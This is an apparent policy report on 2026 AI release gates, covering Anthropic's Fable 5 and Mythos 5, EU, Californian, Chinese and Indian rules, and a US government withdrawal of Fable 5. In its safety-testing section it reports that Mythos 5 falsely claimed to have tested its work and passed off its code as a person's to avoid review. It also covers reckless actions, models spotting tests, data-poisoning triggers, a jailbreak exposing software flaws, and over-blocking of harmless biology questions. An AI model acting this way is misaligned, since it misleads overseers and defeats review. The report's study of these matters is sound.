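Fable 5's wide safety margin makes attacks harder but also often blocks legitimate users' harmless requests. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* reports that Anthropic said the safeguards activated in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. At a rate of 5%, they would activate in 500,000 of every ten million sessions, and most of the people affected are probably doing nothing wrong.

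The drawbacks were greatest in biology. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked, which Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, called "sometimes comically" broad. People asking about their symptoms or lab results were sometimes switched to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that useful and dangerous biology can look alike. Making a live vaccine, for example, means growing the germ it protects against. Anthropic chose to release the model with a crude classifier rather than hold it back for weeks or months while building a more precise one.

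In August 2026, Anthropic reported about 85% fewer biology-related switches to the weaker model after it rewrote the classifier's rules in more detail and retrained it. It found that the new version still generally caught harmful requests and those that could serve good or bad ends. Much of the original margin was therefore temporary and resulted from launching early. But Fable 5 still would not help with virology, toxicology or molecular design, so drug developers could not use it for their work. Anthropic also runs a verification programme that gives life scientists more permissive safeguards, so it can check who is making a request and rely less on guesswork about the request itself.

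Developers can widen or narrow a model's safety margin after launch. After the Amazon report, Anthropic trained a classifier that stopped the reported technique more than 99% of the time but flagged more harmless coding and debugging. The later Fable 5.1 allows some searching for software flaws, though Anthropic designed it to block the same risky exchanges as Fable 5. A safety test should therefore record the margin in use at the time, the attacks stopped and the share of harmless requests blocked, just as a test of a detector has to count false positives.

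### Showing that a model won't act harmfully

A model can cause harm without a malicious user, for example by deleting files that block its task. Anthropic looked for such behaviour in simulated conversations, in reports from staff who used Mythos 5, and in the model's internal activity. It found that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goal, and that its internal activity reflected awareness that it was doing something wrong. In one case during internal use, the model claimed to have tested its work from start to finish when it had not. In another, it tried to pass off its code as a person's to avoid a second review.

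Anthropic still concluded that the risk of significant harm from the model's own actions was very low, though higher than for models before Mythos Preview. Its reasons included the model's behaviour, monitoring, and limits on what the model could access. Such safeguards vary between workplaces, and Anthropic acknowledged that it could monitor the model much less closely inside other companies and governments than in its own offices. To judge whether the model would behave differently for other AI developers, it relied on "a few very lightweight assessments". The conclusion is therefore better supported for Anthropic's own use than for a public release.

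A model might pass a safety test and still act harmfully in unusual circumstances. For example, someone might have tampered with its training data so that a particular phrase triggers this behaviour. Even a million tests would not reveal it if none contained the phrase. Anthropic had seen no successful attack of this kind but said it was difficult to rule one out. Models can also recognise tests, sometimes without any mention of this in their output, so they may behave well in a test but not in real use.

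Testers can look inside the model as well as at what it does, and they can study it doing real work under close supervision. Real work provides more realistic evidence than a simulation, but supervisors have to catch mistakes before they do damage, and the model is being used before anyone has shown that it is safe.

### Testing again after release

In the METR post, a researcher who worked on the laboratory trial writes that they doubt developers could run one before every release. A company usually has only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and launching it. During the eight-week trial, companies launched four new leading models. The trial cost $1.9 million, about as much as some leading biology benchmarks, but it needed the full attention of four people for more than a year.

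METR's post therefore suggests running such trials about twice a year and using quicker benchmarks for the releases in between. If a trial showed a model gave too much help, its developer could tighten the safeguards. The researcher also wants companies to develop safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, because good ones take months to build. This schedule would produce much better evidence than a hurried test before each launch, but a dangerous model could be in use for several months before a trial revealed the problem.

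Monitoring after release can shorten that delay. Anthropic searches past use for patterns of misuse, invites researchers to report jailbreaks, and has said it is setting up a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock. Monitoring requires records of what users do, and Mowshowitz notes that users must let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days to use Fable. Monitoring should work best against attacks that take many requests, such as a long hacking campaign, and offers less protection against someone who needs only one dangerous answer.

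The METR post limits its proposal to releases that a company can at least partly reverse and to cases where a few months of extra risk would be tolerable. Open-weight releases don't qualify, so the evidence gathered before publication has to be strong enough by itself.

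## Laws that require detection tools or test results

Since August 2026, the European Union and California have both required some developers to offer a detector. China requires many AI services to pass a test before they open to the public. In 2024, India briefly required official permission.

| Law | Does release need official approval? | What the developer must show or provide | Pass mark | Status in early December 2026 |
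|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(2) | No, but the marks and detector must be ready at launch | Marked output and a way to detect it | No number; "as far as this is technically feasible" | Applies to new systems since 2 August and older ones since 2 December |
| California AI Transparency Act | No | A free detector for images, video and audio | None | In effect since August |
| India's advisory of 1 March 2024 | Yes, for "under-testing" or "unreliable" models | Not specified | None | Replaced after two weeks |
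| China's filing rules | Yes, for public services that could influence opinion | A safety assessment and supporting documents | Minimum shares of acceptable answers and correct refusals | In force since August 2023 |

### What European law requires

Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires providers of AI systems that generate or manipulate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable form and to make it detectable as AI-made. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) treat these as separate duties, so a provider that watermarks everything but gives nobody a way to check for the watermark is breaking the law.

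The provider must meet both duties by the time it puts the system on the EU market. A detector is therefore a condition of lawful release, much as Knott and colleagues wanted, but the provider judges its own detector and doesn't need official approval before launch. If an authority later disagrees, it can fine the provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two.

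The law requires marking and detection to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, but only "as far as this is technically feasible". The European Commission interprets this as an objective standard, so a provider can't excuse a poor detector by citing its own lack of skill or money. But providers don't have to use methods that aren't yet on the market, and the general cost of a method also affects whether it is considered feasible. Providers must keep up with accepted good practice as it improves, but not with experimental research.

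If a law requires a detector to be only as reliable as current technology allows, a provider that uses the best available text watermark can comply even if a paraphrasing program removes the watermark.

### Who and what the European rule leaves out

Article 50(2) applies to AI systems, such as chatbots and image generators, but not to the models inside them, so a developer that publishes only a model's weights has no marking duty under it. The duty falls on a company that builds a product with those weights, although that company may use the model developer's watermark. Knott and colleagues wanted the duty to fall on the model's developer.

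The European Commission also exempts source code, including its comments, and messages that only machines will read. Technical documents that stay inside the companies concerned can go unmarked under strict conditions. Scenes that a video game generates and discards as it runs can also go unmarked, if marking them isn't feasible and players know that AI made them.

Light editing is exempt too. A provider doesn't have to mark a text after its system corrects the grammar, or a black-and-white photograph after its system adds colour. It must mark a summary, a substantial rewrite, or a photograph from which the system has removed a person in a way that changes the meaning.

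The European Commission counts translation as light editing, which is exempt from marking, although the AI system chooses every word of the result. The exemption makes sense if the aim is to prevent deception, since a faithful translation keeps the author's meaning. It also protects people who write in their own language and have AI translate the text. But a provider can't easily tell whether a person or another AI model wrote the original, so some AI-written text may go unmarked.

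The marking duty took effect on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) was published nine days earlier and amended the AI Act. The amended text, which Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces, gives systems already on the market until 2 December to comply. Providers don't have to mark anything their systems made before August.

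### What the Code of Practice adds

The law gives providers little guidance on what to build, but the Code of Practice, which the European Commission published on 10 June, is much more specific. Six independent experts led the drafting, and more than 187 participants took part. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents EU member states, found the Code adequate on 8 and 9 July, according to the law firm Reed Smith.

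Signing the Code is voluntary. Authorities will mainly check whether signatories follow it. Companies that don't sign have to show that their own methods are adequate, and the European Commission suggests that they compare those methods with the Code's and explain any gaps. They can also expect more requests for information. The Code is therefore the closest thing the EU has to a definition of an adequate detector, although following it isn't conclusive proof of compliance.

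For images, audio, video and text inside files such as PDFs, the Code generally requires both signed metadata and a watermark that people can't perceive. Taking a screenshot removes the metadata, but the watermark may survive. Plain text can't carry metadata, so the Code requires only a watermark, and it exempts passages under 200 tokens.

Keeping a log of output is optional and isn't enough by itself. The Code's drafters mention that logging poses privacy risks, costs money and is difficult at scale. A company that keeps a log must let users control what it stores and for how long.

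Detectors that need no mark are also optional, because the drafters thought them too immature to meet the law's requirements. That judgement is fair for images and video but less fair for unaltered text. However, a provider has to recognise the output of its own system, and these detectors do that less well than they recognise AI-generated text in general.

### Who can use the detectors

The Code normally requires a free public detector for systems whose output the public may see. Providers with fewer than a million monthly users may charge people who make very large numbers of requests, if the detector is expensive to run. Freshfields, another law firm, notes that this exception was new in the final version. Regulators, journalists, researchers, schools and civil society groups always get unlimited requests for free.

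A detector must also outlast the model it was made for. If a company that signed the Code replaces its detector, the new one must still recognise everything the old one did. If the company stops offering a detector, for example because it goes out of business, it must give the tool to the authorities. Otherwise, marks on old images could become useless as soon as a company failed.

Plain text is the main exception to public access. Because text watermarks are less reliable, a company may restrict text detectors to verified experts until better ones become standard. This protects people from misleading results but excludes most ordinary readers.

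The law requires providers to inform people no later than their first exposure to the content. The European Commission interprets first exposure as the moment someone opens the detector to check an item. A person who never checks may therefore learn nothing, unless a separate rule requires a visible label, as one does for deepfakes. In *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*, Ball (2026) calls this "Machine-Only Transparency" and gives the example of someone who receives a marked image in a group chat and learns nothing from the mark.

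### A test without a number

Companies that sign the Code commit to testing their marks and detectors before launch and regularly afterwards. They must measure error rates on a range of items that vary in length and subject, including material their system did not make. As far as possible, they must test on items that the developer did not use to build the system. This closely resembles the one testing principle that Knott and colleagues proposed in 2023.

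The Code requires "a high level of reliability" but sets no maximum false positive rate or minimum detection rate. Suppose one company's detector misses 5% of marked passages and another's misses 30%. Both companies could call their detectors highly reliable, and an authority would have to decide whether the second detector performs as well as current methods allow.

Current technology cannot satisfy all the robustness requirements, which cover compression, cropping, paraphrasing, repeated translation, and printing and scanning a page. Companies must also test their marks against deliberate attempts to remove or copy them. A company that reports its results honestly will therefore have to rely on the feasibility limit.

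Tech Policy Press points out that there are no agreed benchmarks yet, so companies will start with their own. They can choose whether to bring in outside experts. They must show their documentation to an authority that gives a reason for asking, but the Code doesn't require them to publish their error rates. WITNESS (2026), a human rights group, listed public reporting and open-weight models among the areas that needed stronger rules in its response to an earlier draft.

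Private results in different formats are hard to compare. A 1% false positive rate on long essays is not equivalent to 1% on short posts, and outsiders won't know which one a company measured. Under the Code, common benchmarks are expected to replace these internal tests eventually, and the European Commission will review the Code at least every two years.

Companies also have until 2 February 2027 to make their watermark detectors work together. They can agree on a standard way to send an item to the right detectors, build a shared detector, or add a public "signpost" to each item that identifies which detector to use. A signpost would avoid many of the extra false alarms from pooling detectors, because anyone checking an item would need only one. However, someone trying to hide an item's origin could try to remove the signpost as well as the watermark.

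### How Anthropic complied

Anthropic is the clearest public example of a company changing its product because of the European law. It signed the Code in July 2026 and announced a watermark for Claude's text the following month. Anthropic applies the watermark worldwide because it doesn't yet have a durable way to limit it to one region.

By early December the watermark also covered many older models. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists 19 models with text watermarks, including Claude Opus 3. The watermark also appears when customers use these models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Images and other supported files carry signed metadata if Claude makes them on a platform that offers this feature.

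Anthropic warns that six of its older models may not watermark their text reliably if a software developer changes the settings that control how much a model varies its choice of words. A developer could therefore weaken the watermark without editing the text. Ordinary users of the Claude app are less likely to change these settings.

Anyone can check a file for Claude's metadata with a free public tool, but Anthropic's *Check if a file was made with Claude* notes that the tool doesn't check text. Text detection is in private preview for groups such as regulators, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers and schools, and some businesses that must check their own Claude output can also apply. Anthropic plans to widen access. The Code allows these restrictions, but an ordinary reader still can't use the detector to check whether Claude wrote an online review.

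Anthropic gives no detection rate, false positive rate or minimum length on its help page, so outsiders can see that the company has introduced a watermark but not how well its detector works. Desyatirikov's attempts to confirm the watermark without the key show how hard it is to find this out independently.

Watermarking appears to have little downside for users. Anthropic found no effect on quality in its own tests and says that watermarking doesn't raise the price of using a model. When Google DeepMind watermarked some of Gemini's answers, users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings showed no significant difference. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reported that experts had rejected claims that watermarks make AI writing worse. This evidence weakens one argument against a detector requirement, at least for this kind of watermark.

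### OpenAI's unused watermark

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then at OpenAI, proposed a text watermark in 2022, and Anthropic traces its own method to that proposal. OpenAI built a version but did not release it, partly because it feared losing users.

After The Wall Street Journal reported on OpenAI's watermark in August 2024, OpenAI updated a post on its website to describe the watermark as highly accurate and fairly resistant to local changes. But OpenAI said people could defeat it by translating the text, rewording it with another model, or asking ChatGPT to put a special character between words and then deleting those characters. OpenAI also worried that the watermark would stigmatise non-native speakers who use AI to help them write in English.

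Those problems remain, but the commercial situation has changed. According to the European Commission, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Mistral have signed the part of the Code that covers marking and detection. The Code commits them to watermarking plain text of 200 tokens or more. Information Age reported in August that OpenAI could follow Anthropic in introducing a text watermark. A company that marks its output is now less likely to lose users to a major rival that doesn't, which supports Knott and colleagues' argument for a common rule.

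The companies that signed are at different stages. Google watermarked Gemini's text before the law took effect. In 2025 it introduced a portal for checking several kinds of content, but opened it first to selected testers and put journalists and researchers on a waiting list. Meta and Mistral publish weights for some of their models. They can mark text in their own chat services, but they can't make people who run downloaded copies do the same.

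The European Commission lists 95 signatories for the marking and detection section, many of them small companies. The list doesn't include xAI, Midjourney or DeepSeek. These companies must still comply with Article 50(2) if they offer generative systems in the EU, but they have to justify their own methods.

It is too early to judge how strictly authorities will enforce the rule. They gained their powers on 2 August, and the extra time for older systems expired on 2 December. Jarovsky (2026) reminded companies of the fines that day in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*. The EU's AI Office supervises systems whose provider also made the underlying model, which should include ChatGPT and Claude. National authorities supervise most others. Anyone can file a complaint, but members of the public will struggle to show that a text detector doesn't work if they can't use it.

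### California's free detector

California passed its AI Transparency Act, SB 942, in 2024. It covers companies whose generative AI systems have more than a million monthly users and are available to the public in the state. These companies must offer a free public tool for checking whether their system made or altered an image, video or audio recording. The law doesn't cover text, where watermarks are easiest to remove because rewording can erase them.

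The company must also put a hidden disclosure in the content, with its name, the system's name and version, the time of creation and a unique identifier. As far as technically feasible, this disclosure must be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove. The tool must find this information and accept both uploaded files and web links, and the company may restrict access to the tool only to deal with demonstrable security risks. The law sets no error rate and doesn't require a test before release.

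An amendment, AB 853, delayed California's law from January 2026 to 2 August to match the EU's date. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg confirmed that the rules took effect that week. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. A company that broke one requirement for a year would owe about $1.8 million, far less than the EU's maximum fine.

AB 853 also adds a rule that is closer to a release gate. From 1 January 2027, websites that let Californians download the code or weights of generative AI systems must not knowingly offer a system that fails to add the required disclosures. A developer could lose access to a major model repository without any state official reviewing its system. Users could still remove the disclosure code after downloading a system, but sites would have a reason to refuse systems released without it.

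### India's two weeks of permission

On 1 March 2024 India's technology ministry sent online platforms an advisory telling them to get the government's explicit permission before offering users in India any AI model that was "under-testing" or "unreliable". Platforms also had to label the output as possibly unreliable and report on their compliance within 15 days. The advisory came days after a minister accused Google's Gemini of breaking Indian law with an answer about Prime Minister Narendra Modi.

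The ministry did not explain how a developer could prove a model was reliable, who would test it or how long permission would take. Nearly every language model makes mistakes, so the word "unreliable" could have covered all of them. Start-up founders and investors objected, and within days a minister said the demand applied to large platforms, not start-ups.

On 15 March the ministry replaced the advisory and dropped the need for permission, but kept the advice on labelling unreliable output. The episode was too short to show how prior approval affects safety or innovation. But it shows how badly an approval process can work without a test or a pass mark, because developers could not prepare for it and officials had no stated grounds for refusing them.

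### China's test before public service

China has the most developed pre-release requirements. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in effect since 15 August 2023, require a safety assessment and an official filing for any generative AI service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people. Regulators apply this requirement to most public chatbots. The rules don't cover research or a company's internal use if the company doesn't offer the service to the public in mainland China.

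The provider first tests its own service or hires someone to test it. It sends the results, along with information on its training data, safeguards and blocked keywords, to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator. Officials can test the service with their own questions before the case goes to the national office. The process is formally a filing, but in practice a provider needs the regulator's acceptance before it can open the service to the public. Companies that build an app on a model that has already passed can usually complete a simpler local registration instead.

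TC260-003, a technical document from February 2024, sets out what the assessment should cover. The provider has to write its own banks of test questions and draw samples from them.

| Test | Minimum question bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable answers | 2,000 questions covering 31 risks | 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
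| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | Refuses no more than 5% |

A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, replaced the document on 1 November 2025 and kept its basic approach and pass marks. It is formally a recommended standard, but it shows companies what regulators expect.

The limit on refusals works like a limit on false positives. A chatbot that refused every question would pass the second test but fail the third. Some of the questions it should answer concern China's political system, history and culture, so a provider can't block every sensitive subject. The EU's Code has no equivalent pair of thresholds for detectors.

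The pass marks are easy to apply but don't provide much assurance. A service can pass with unacceptable answers to 100 of 1,000 questions. A model can also pass by luck. If it would refuse 93% of all the questions it should refuse, it has roughly a one-in-ten chance of reaching the required 95% on a sample of 300, and a provider that fails can draw another sample. The provider also writes the questions, so it can train the model on similar ones. Officials' own questions are a useful check on such training.

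The tests mostly measure whether the model produces content that the Chinese government considers unacceptable. Of the 31 risks, eight concern breaches of "core socialist values", which include harm to the country's image and calls to overthrow the state, as well as terrorism and pornography. Nine concern discrimination. The rest cover commercial wrongdoing, violations of people's rights, and accuracy in specialised services.

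Under TC260-003, providers should also pay attention to long-term dangers, such as models that deceive people or copy themselves, and to the use of AI to create malicious software or biological and chemical weapons. But the document sets no test or pass mark for these dangers. A chatbot could therefore pass while giving an expert useful help with a weapon, if the provider's questions didn't reveal it. China's testing requirement shows that a government can run a large testing programme, but it provides little evidence on whether such a programme can prevent catastrophes.

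### What China's gate has done

The regulator had accepted 302 services by the end of 2024, 238 of them in that year, and 346 by the end of March 2025. So the requirement hasn't stopped Chinese companies from launching large numbers of models. However, the regulator publishes the names of services that pass but not those that fail or give up, so the total doesn't show how many services the requirement kept off the market.

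The process can cause long delays. Baidu presented its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 but didn't open it to the general public until 31 August, when regulators cleared a first group of services. Much of that wait came before the rules took effect. In July 2024 the Financial Times reported that an AI company in Hangzhou had failed its first review without a clear explanation. The company passed the second time, but the whole process took months.

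Regulators may delay some releases for reasons unrelated to a model's answers. In June 2025 the Financial Times reported that tensions between Beijing and Washington had stalled regulatory approval of Apple's plan to launch AI features in China with Alibaba. If so, meeting the pass marks was not enough to get approval. Kapoor and Narayanan see this political risk in licensing, though China's government already had extensive control over publishing before it regulated AI.

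China also acts against services that skip the process. In June 2025 the Cyberspace Administration reported that it had taken action against more than 3,500 AI apps, agents and other products in the first stage of a campaign against AI misuse. This stage targeted unfiled services as well as other violations, such as offering tools for making fake nude images, and the total doesn't separate them.

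Since September 2025 China has also required providers to label AI-generated content and put hidden marks in file metadata. Providers must give information about their labelling when they file a service or submit a safety assessment, so the same review now covers both content marks and a safety test. But the hidden mark is mainly metadata, which anyone can remove, and providers don't have to prove that a detector would still recognise the content without it.

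## The United States government's review of new models in 2026

No American law requires developers to submit models to the government before release. Yet in June 2026 federal officials forced one company to withdraw its two newest models and persuaded another to postpone a launch. Both interventions came within weeks of an executive order stating that it did not create a licensing system.

### Testing by agreement

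CAISI tests models with their developers' permission. On 5 May 2026 it announced agreements with three more developers, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The agreements let CAISI evaluate models before public release and study them afterwards. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased. Developers often supply versions with weaker safeguards or none. Staff from other agencies may take part, and some of the work can take place in classified settings.

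NIST presents the agreements as a way to share information and encourage voluntary improvements. It mentions no power to hold a model back.

In April, the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview pushed the White House towards a more formal arrangement. Lennett (2026) reported in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* that the White House had an order ready in late May and had invited AI executives to the signing, but abruptly postponed it. The main dispute was over how long the government could have a model before other trusted partners received it. The May draft allowed up to 90 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), while some industry officials wanted 14. The order that President Trump signed on 2 June allows up to 30.

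### What the order says

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency 60 days to set up a classified set of benchmarks for hacking ability and a "voluntary framework" for developers. The NSA's director would use the benchmarks to decide whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model". Under the framework, a developer could ask whether its model was covered, give the government early access, and choose with officials which trusted partners would get the model first.

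The 30 days come before release to those partners, so a developer that followed every step could wait a month for the government and then spend more time with partners before releasing the model to the public.

The benchmarks determine which models the process covers, but the order sets no score that a model must reach before release. It also doesn't mention biological weapons or loss of control. Section 3 authorises no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", so under the order's terms a developer could give the government a model, be told that the review found problems, and still release it.

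A standard clause at the end of the order leaves agencies' existing legal powers intact, so an agency could still use an older law against a model. Another states that the order creates no right anyone can enforce against the government in court, so a developer can't use the order itself to challenge a slow or unfair review.

### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to vetted partners on 9 June. The government had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards beforehand by attacking them. According to the security news site teiss, a person close to the company said that officials had also approved the release, though any such approval lasted three days.

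Amazon researchers found a way to prompt Fable 5 into identifying several software flaws and, in one case, writing code that showed how to exploit one. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called the Treasury Secretary, according to *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (2026). The White House asked the NSA to help review the problem, and the NSA replied that it believed users could remove the model's guardrails.

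Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) gives two differing accounts of Friday 12 June. An administration official told reporters that the government had spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source described a call at 1 p.m. that gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further details.

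The Commerce Department's letter, which arrived at 5:21 p.m., required Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including those inside the United States and on its own staff. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone. By about 10 p.m., the public had lost access to Fable 5.

The government gave several reasons, mostly through officials' remarks. The letter cited a risk that the models would reach foreign military intelligence services. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported another concern, that China might have gained access to Mythos and could try to copy it. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said that the administration had asked Amodei to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Fortune (2026)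 reported that senior officials called the controls a last resort. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a source close to Anthropic denied that the company had ever refused to fix anything and said officials had given it no details.

Anthropic objected mainly to the standard for recalling a model. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, officials had offered only verbal evidence of one narrow bypass. The company argued that applying that standard to everyone would essentially stop all leading developers from launching new models. It then tried the same tasks on other models. Many weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model it tested, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same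 demonstration.

If Anthropic is right, attackers could still get everything in the Amazon report elsewhere after Fable 5 was taken away. But Anthropic's tests covered only the flaws in that report, and the NSA's reported conclusion was broader. A method that at first exposes harmless findings might later expose worse ones. Just Security noted at the time that the government had published neither the order nor its reasons, so outsiders could not judge whether it had evidence of a broader weakness.

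Some observers doubted that the bypass was the real reason. Anthropic was already in court over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply chain risk. Dean Ball, who had served briefly in the Trump administration, said he couldn't tell whether officials were targeting the company or were simply extreme hawks, and called the result "cartoonish". The security researcher Peter Girnus blamed Anthropic, which had spent months describing its product as too dangerous for general release. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes both.

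The government removed the restrictions in stages. On 26 June the Commerce Department exempted certain trusted partners from the rule on Mythos 5, and more than 100 American companies and federal agencies regained access, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Meanwhile, Anthropic trained the classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also raises more false alarms. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the two sides had worked to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests, a vague term that could cover almost any condition.

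CAISI tested the safeguards from before and after the change and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. That makes the withdrawal harder to justify, because the government's own testers thought well of the version the government had stopped.

Anthropic also promised that, for models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, it would give officials earlier access to the model and its safeguards, assign staff to help them test, and tell them about serious jailbreaks. It would supply computing power for government research too. These promises are voluntary, but Anthropic made them after the government had shown it could shut down the company's best product in an afternoon.

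### GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone in late June. Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* that the administration asked the company to stagger the launch and let officials approve access customer by customer. On 26 June OpenAI released a limited preview to a small group of partners, and it had told the government which partners were taking part. Altman called this "bad news" and said the company was working to make the model generally available as fast as it could.

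The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July, and OpenAI went ahead the next day. OpenAI and Altman attributed the delay to the government's request, not to a failed test. The company called the arrangement a short-term step while it worked with officials on a process they could repeat for later models.

On 21 July, Google said it had given the government access to 3.5 Flash Cyber before release. Unlike the other two cases, this one involved no reported restriction, and it looks much more like the cooperation the order describes.

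### The unpublished framework

The White House said on 3 August that it had completed the voluntary framework on time. The next day its staff went through the document with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. The administration did not plan to publish it or share the details with companies outside the process, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Axios expected rules on confidentiality, insider threats and intellectual property during the government's early access. It was unclear who could become a trusted partner. Participants had discussed open models, but outsiders did not know what, if anything, they had decided.

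*‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) quotes a post in which Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Keeping the test questions secret makes sense, because developers could train for them and detailed hacking tasks might help attackers. But officials could publish who makes the decision, how long it may take and what happens after a bad result without revealing the questions.

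The process meant to formalise testing reduced what the public could learn from it. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered. In a lawsuit over public records, the White House cyber office withheld all 30 documents about the framework, partly on national security grounds, according to Reed (2026) in *White House withholds AI testing framework records*. Officials had also told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the June order, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

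### Sharing models with Britain

The American review also affected testing abroad. In September, reports emerged that AISI would not get to test new OpenAI and Anthropic models. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. The dispute stemmed from a request by Washington about sharing models with the institute, which Washington reversed in October. That month, Conner still listed as an open question whether the framework prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

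Losing AISI would have made the evidence on new models worse, because its experts had found a weakness in Fable 5 that another outside tester missed. A second government's testers can also check a conclusion that the first government keeps secret.

### The autumn releases

On 29 September Trump and the heads of several AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. The companies agreed to keep robust internal controls, have an independent auditor check them, and set up board committees to read the auditor's reports. None of these steps requires anyone's approval before a release. The accord states that they may later become law. Trump praised the industry's "self-policing" and called the accord morally binding, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026).

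It is not publicly clear whether the government delayed or refused any model that autumn. With the framework secret and CAISI's reports on hold, the public might never learn of a private request to a developer unless the developer mentioned it, as OpenAI did in June.

Developers also announced delays of their own. OpenAI paused some work on Astra in August and released it in September. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would hold back its latest model for six weeks and limit employees' use of it, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). He said the classifiers meant to catch misuse were not yet good enough for a model that capable, and that the delay could last longer if they hadn't improved enough by January. Anthropic's delay was longer than either of the government's interventions in June, and the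 company gave a clearer reason for it, although it was again judging its own model.

### Judging the record

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Stated standard | None published in advance | None published in advance |
| Evidence | Amazon's report and an NSA review; the government did not publish its reasons | OpenAI cited a government request, not a test result |
| Delay | About 18 days for Fable 5; 14 for the first users of Mythos 5 to return | 13 days between the limited preview and the public launch |
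| Way to appeal | None in the order; a customer sued over the export controls | None in the order; OpenAI agreed to the request |
| Known safety gain | A classifier that blocks one technique; promises of closer testing | Possibly a head start for the chosen partners |

The delays were short compared with the months Chinese companies have waited for approval or the years a drug maker waits. Uncertainty was a bigger problem for developers. Anthropic had let the government test Fable 5 before launch and still lost the model three days after launch. A developer can plan for a fixed 30-day review much more easily than for an order that may arrive at any time, under a standard the developer has never seen.

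The new classifier is the clearest safety gain, but it's a small one if weaker models could find the same flaws. Anthropic might also have built it without an export order, since it says it had planned to keep updating its safeguards as it learned of new jailbreaks. The episode also produced a draft scale for rating jailbreaks, which may do more good because it could give officials a reason to leave minor ones alone and act quickly on major ones.

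GPT-5.6's limited preview could have helped security teams repair their systems before attackers got the model. Whether it did depends on who the partners were and how they used those 13 days. Neither side has explained this in detail.

### Licensing without a statute

In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, Adam Conner argues that the president now controls the release of leading models without explicit authority from Congress. He says officials determine the standards, who gets early access and when the public may use a model, and that these steps together amount to a licence even though no single one does. He imagines a president secretly giving a new model to one party's national committee before an election and denying it to the other's. *What Should Be Done* (2026), a post from the Foundation for American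 Innovation, another think tank, had already called the order a de facto licensing regime in June.

The administration's first answer is that the order's text disclaims licensing. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, gave a fuller answer at a House hearing in July (S&P Global, 2026). He said the letter to Anthropic "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, and he pointed to CAISI as the body that assesses models for the department. When a member asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward, Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they didn't follow the path set out in the order.

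That reply largely supports the critics' point, because a developer may decline the review but then risks an export order that could remove its model from the market.

Conner's charge that the export controls starkly contradict the order is less straightforward as a matter of law. The order's disclaimer limits only what its own section authorises, and the Commerce Department relied instead on its power under export law, which the order did not change.

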